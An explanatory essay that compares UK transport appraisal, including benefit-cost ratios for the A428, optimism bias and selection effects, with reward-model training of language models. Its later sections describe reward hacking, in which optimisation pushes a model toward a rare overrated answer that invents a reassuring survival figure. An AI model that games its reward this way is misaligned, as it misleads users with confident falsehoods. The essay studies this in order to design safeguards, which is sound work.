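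That variation doesn't affect the ratio. The A428's ratio would still be 1.63 if every minute saved went to the richest commuters in St Neots. Who benefits can still affect the decision, because HM Treasury treats distribution as part of value for money. Officials who use income weights must also show the unweighted figures.

In the Department for Transport's *Transport Appraisal Review* (2026), an independent panel advises against going much further. It argues that the average income of a project's users is a blunt and rather arbitrary guide to who benefits, and that distribution should remain a descriptive part of the assessment. In its *Appraisal, Modelling and Evaluation Strategy* (2026), published alongside the review, the department nevertheless promises new guidance on distribution that builds on its research into income weights.

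### The trouble with a single ratio

HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) promised to "clamp down" on over-reliance on the ratio of benefits to costs, while keeping the ratio as one important measure. It found no conclusive evidence that the method itself was biased against any region, despite complaints from the regions.

Under the 2026 edition, officials should not reject a proposal just because its ratio falls below a fixed threshold. A project that returns less than a pound for each pound spent can still be worthwhile if its unpriced benefits are large, though officials should examine it closely.

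Thresholds are also risky because the ratio depends partly on how analysts classify effects. HM Treasury points out that an analyst can record extra carbon emissions either as a negative benefit or as a cost. These figures for the A428 are in millions of pounds and include the reliability and wider economic effects.

| | Carbon as a negative benefit | Carbon as a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 726.5 | 908.5 |
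| Costs | 444.4 | 626.4 |
| **Benefits minus costs** | **282.1** | **282.1** |
| **Ratio** | **1.63** | **1.45** |

The department counts only effects on the transport budget as costs, which gives a ratio of 1.63. It marks a project down when the ratio is below 1.5, so the other convention could have lowered the A428's "medium" rating without any change to the road.

HM Treasury wants officials to compare ratios only between different ways of meeting the same objective. The Department for Transport's panel disagrees, because it found large differences in ratios between spending programmes and thinks ministers could use them to move money. Suppose the weakest project in the roads programme returns £1.20 for each pound, and the best unfunded rail project returns £2.50. Moving £10 million from the road to the rail project would gain £13 million. For the panel's argument to hold, the ratios have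 to be comparable only for borderline projects like these, since good projects should get money either way. But if the road's main purpose is something without a price, such as reconnecting an isolated town, the £13 million gain might not be real.

### Do totals change decisions?

The best evidence on whether politicians follow appraisals comes from Scandinavia. In *Does Benefit-Cost Efficiency Influence Transport Investment Decisions?*, Eliasson, Börjesson and colleagues (2015) examined how Sweden and Norway choose road projects. In Norway, neither a project's benefits nor its costs seemed to affect whether it was chosen. In Sweden, civil servants strongly favoured projects with high benefit-cost ratios, especially among expensive projects. Swedish politicians responded only weakly to the ratio, and only for small projects. Governments in both countries tended to favour regions where they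 had strong electoral support.

*Do cost-benefit analyses influence transport investment decisions?* (Eliasson and Lundberg, 2010) compares how planners and politicians ranked projects for Sweden's 2010–21 transport plan. A project's ratio influenced the planners' ranking, mostly when the ratio was low or moderate, but did not influence the politicians' ranking. *Why don't cost-benefit results count for more?* (Sager, 2016) starts from the finding that a Norwegian road's ratio is almost uncorrelated with its chance of entering the National Transport Plan.

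Politicians might read the analysis carefully and decide that the unpriced effects matter more, so a missing correlation doesn't prove that they ignore it. The electoral pattern makes it hard to believe that unpriced effects are the full explanation, though loyal regions could happen to have more of the problems that roads solve.

Appraisal can also change a project before any politician sees it. Andersson, Hultkrantz and colleagues (2018), in *Economic Analysis and Investment Priorities in Sweden’s Transport Sector*, report that Swedish planners seem to trim projects that must pass an appraisal, cutting construction costs without losing much benefit, and that they do this less when a project already looks profitable. A study based only on which projects the government picks would miss this effect.

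HM Treasury's review found that officials rely too much on the ratio, but people told the transport panel that final decision makers may give appraisals little or no weight, at least for large local development programmes. Both could be true if officials use the ratio to screen proposals early and ministers then choose among the remaining ones on other grounds.

### Effects without a price

British transport appraisals rate landscape, biodiversity, historic buildings and water only on the seven-point scale. ICE, the professional body for civil engineers, says ratios often miss social impacts and resilience as well.

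This can lead planners to trim a project in ways that make it worse. Suppose a bypass costs £50 million and has priced benefits of £60 million, a ratio of 1.2. The design includes a £5 million bridge that lets deer and other animals cross the road. Dropping the bridge cuts the cost to £45 million and leaves the priced benefits unchanged, so the ratio rises to 1.33. But local people may have been willing to pay £10 million for the bridge.

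The Green Book offers a partial remedy. An analyst can work out how much an unpriced benefit would need to be worth to change the result, and say whether that is plausible. The wildlife bridge is worth building if people value it at more than £5 million, which is £100 each for 50,000 residents. A minister may find that figure easier to judge than the words "moderate adverse".

Reward scores also leave some effects out. An annotator comparing two answers about a diagnosis usually can't check the survival figures in them. If she picks the more confident answer, the score rewards confidence and doesn't count accuracy. An appraisal at least has a row for biodiversity, even when no one has put a monetary value on it, whereas a reward score doesn't record what the annotators couldn't check.

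### Why forecasts disappoint

Finished projects often turn out worse than their appraisals predicted. This was true of most of the English roads evaluated recently. Andersson and colleagues regard underestimated construction costs as a main concern with Swedish appraisals, because low estimates make projects look better than they are.

One explanation is that promoters skew their forecasts in favor of their projects. A council that wants a bypass gains little from a pessimistic estimate, and it often pays the consultants who produce it. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg has long argued that promoters deliberately understate costs. The British panel heard of cost estimates based on extremely outdated information, which could be deliberate or careless.

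In 2013, Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau explored another explanation that doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. If a government picks the projects with the most favorable forecasts, it will tend to pick those whose forecasts are too optimistic.

Suppose 90 proposed roads would each cost £100 million. Thirty would bring benefits of £80 million, thirty £100 million and thirty £120 million. Honest analysts forecast the benefits, and whatever the true figure, each forecast is equally likely to be £30 million too low, exactly right or £30 million too high. The government builds every road with a forecast of at least £110 million.

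| True benefits | Forecast | Roads built |
|---|---|---|
| £80m | £110m | 10 |
| £100m | £130m | 10 |
| £120m | £120m | 10 |
| £120m | £150m | 10 |
| **Average: £105m** | **Average: £127.5m** | **40** |

Across all 90 proposals the forecasts are right on average, but they average £22.5 million too high for the 40 roads the government builds and £18 million too low for the 50 it rejects. Nobody will discover the errors for the rejected roads, because those roads are never built. Using the forecasts still helps, because the chosen roads are better than the average proposal. If the government built only the ten roads with forecasts of £150 million, it would get better roads, but the forecasts would be too high by an even larger amount, £30 million per road.

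The Norwegian evidence helps to separate the two explanations. If ratios have almost no influence on which roads a government builds, picking by ratio can't produce much of this effect. Norway has still had cost overruns, so something else probably causes them there, although a similar selection could happen earlier, when planners choose which designs to develop.

HM Treasury requires analysts to correct for over-optimism by raising costs and lowering benefits, ideally by the average error on similar past projects. This makes the total more realistic, but if every road gets the same percentage correction, the ranking stays the same, and the road that is really worth £80 million still looks nearly as good as one worth £120 million. The transport panel says such corrections have little value unless they vary accurately between projects.

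### When the score is the objective

A transport department chooses from a short list of options, and people told the panel that detailed appraisal rarely covers more than one of them. A language model can produce an enormous number of different responses to a single prompt, and training in effect selects among all of them.

Halpern and colleagues give the formula for an idealised case in which training reaches its optimum:

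new probability of a response ∝ original probability × e^(k × score).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The formula uses it because the probabilities have to be rescaled to add up to 1. The number k is the strength of the optimisation. The developer raises it by weakening the penalty for drifting from the original model.

Suppose every response to a prompt is equally good, and the reward model correctly scores all of them at 0 except one, which it overrates. The table shows how often the trained model gives the overrated response in two such cases.

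| Strength (k) | Starts at 50% of answers, overrated by 0.1 | Starts at one in a million, overrated by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 0.0007% |
| 5 | 62% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 73% | 99.8% |

An error of 0.1 is harmless when k is 1 but changes almost a quarter of the answers when k is 10. The larger error goes unnoticed at first because it affects a very rare response, which might be a fluent answer that invents a reassuring survival figure. When k doubles from 5 to 10, that response accounts for almost all the answers.

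This is the selection effect from the 90 roads on a much larger scale. The more responses there are, the larger the biggest error is likely to be, and the exponential gives more weight to whichever response has it. The errors can come from the annotators, from too little data or from the way the reward model combines the preferences of people who disagree.

A developer can keep k low, but this also limits the real improvements. If one response is truly better than its rival by 1 and both start out equally likely, the model gives the better one 73% of the time when k is 1 and 99% of the time when k is 5. In this example, a k of 5 looks like a good compromise as long as the rare response is overrated by only 2. If it were overrated by 3, the model would give it 77% of the time. The developer has to choose k without knowing how large the worst error is.

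### Which safeguards carry over

Anyone who doubts the value an appraisal puts on time savings can redo the multiplication, because the department publishes its national values of time in a data book, as Dekker and colleagues note. The panel wants results simple enough to check on the back of an envelope. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish principles for their models, but a principle that favours both honesty and kindness doesn't specify how much of one to give up for the other. The reward model contains those trade-offs, but they are spread over thousands of numbers or more, and publishing them would help few readers. Wojtowicz and colleagues propose that developers state a weight for each person or group, which would be closer to publishing a data book.

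Testing assumptions carries over better to AI. HM Treasury requires analysts to find out how far a key assumption would have to change before the preferred option stopped being worthwhile. For the A428, if nothing else changed, journey time savings would have to be 45% lower before costs exceeded benefits. A developer can do a similar calculation with the formula. If a model gives the gentle answer nine times as often as the blunt one, and the blunt one scores 0.5 higher, the two become equally common when k reaches 4.4.

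Such a test covers only responses that somebody has thought of. The transport panel suggests a broader question for roads, "what would need to be true for this to be a bad decision?" Developers can ask it too, by paying people to look for bad answers that score well. Checking what would happen with different annotators takes more work, because the developer has to fit the reward model again and perhaps retrain the language model, whereas an appraiser can change the value of time in a spreadsheet in seconds.

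British ministers should also get a summary table for each option, showing the priced and unpriced effects, the risks, the cost to the public sector and the effects on different groups. A developer can produce a table of winners and losers by estimating each annotator's preferences separately, if it has recorded who gave which label and has enough labels from each person. People who never labelled anything have no row unless the developer adds one. Because training doesn't use the table, the developer has to act on it, either by refusing to release the model or by turning a row into a limit on harm during training.

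The last safeguard is to check the estimates after a project is finished. The Department for Transport has published more than eighty evaluations since 2013. It plans to calculate more ratios from actual results, where appropriate, and to compare the estimated and actual costs of finished projects. HM Treasury has begun to consistently publish the business cases for major projects, so outsiders can make some of these comparisons themselves.

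Evaluation should work better for AI than for roads in some ways. A road's traffic takes years to settle, but a developer can collect new judgements on a trained model's answers within days. The damaging errors will be concentrated in those answers, because training favours whatever the reward model overrates. The developer can also examine responses that training made rare, while a transport department can't observe the traffic on a road it never built. If the results are disappointing, the developer can retrain the model, whereas roads are rarely removed once built.

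However, the new judgements have to come from people who can see what the original annotators missed, such as oncologists with time to look up a survival figure. If the original annotators preferred an invented figure because they couldn't check it, another group like them will probably prefer it too.
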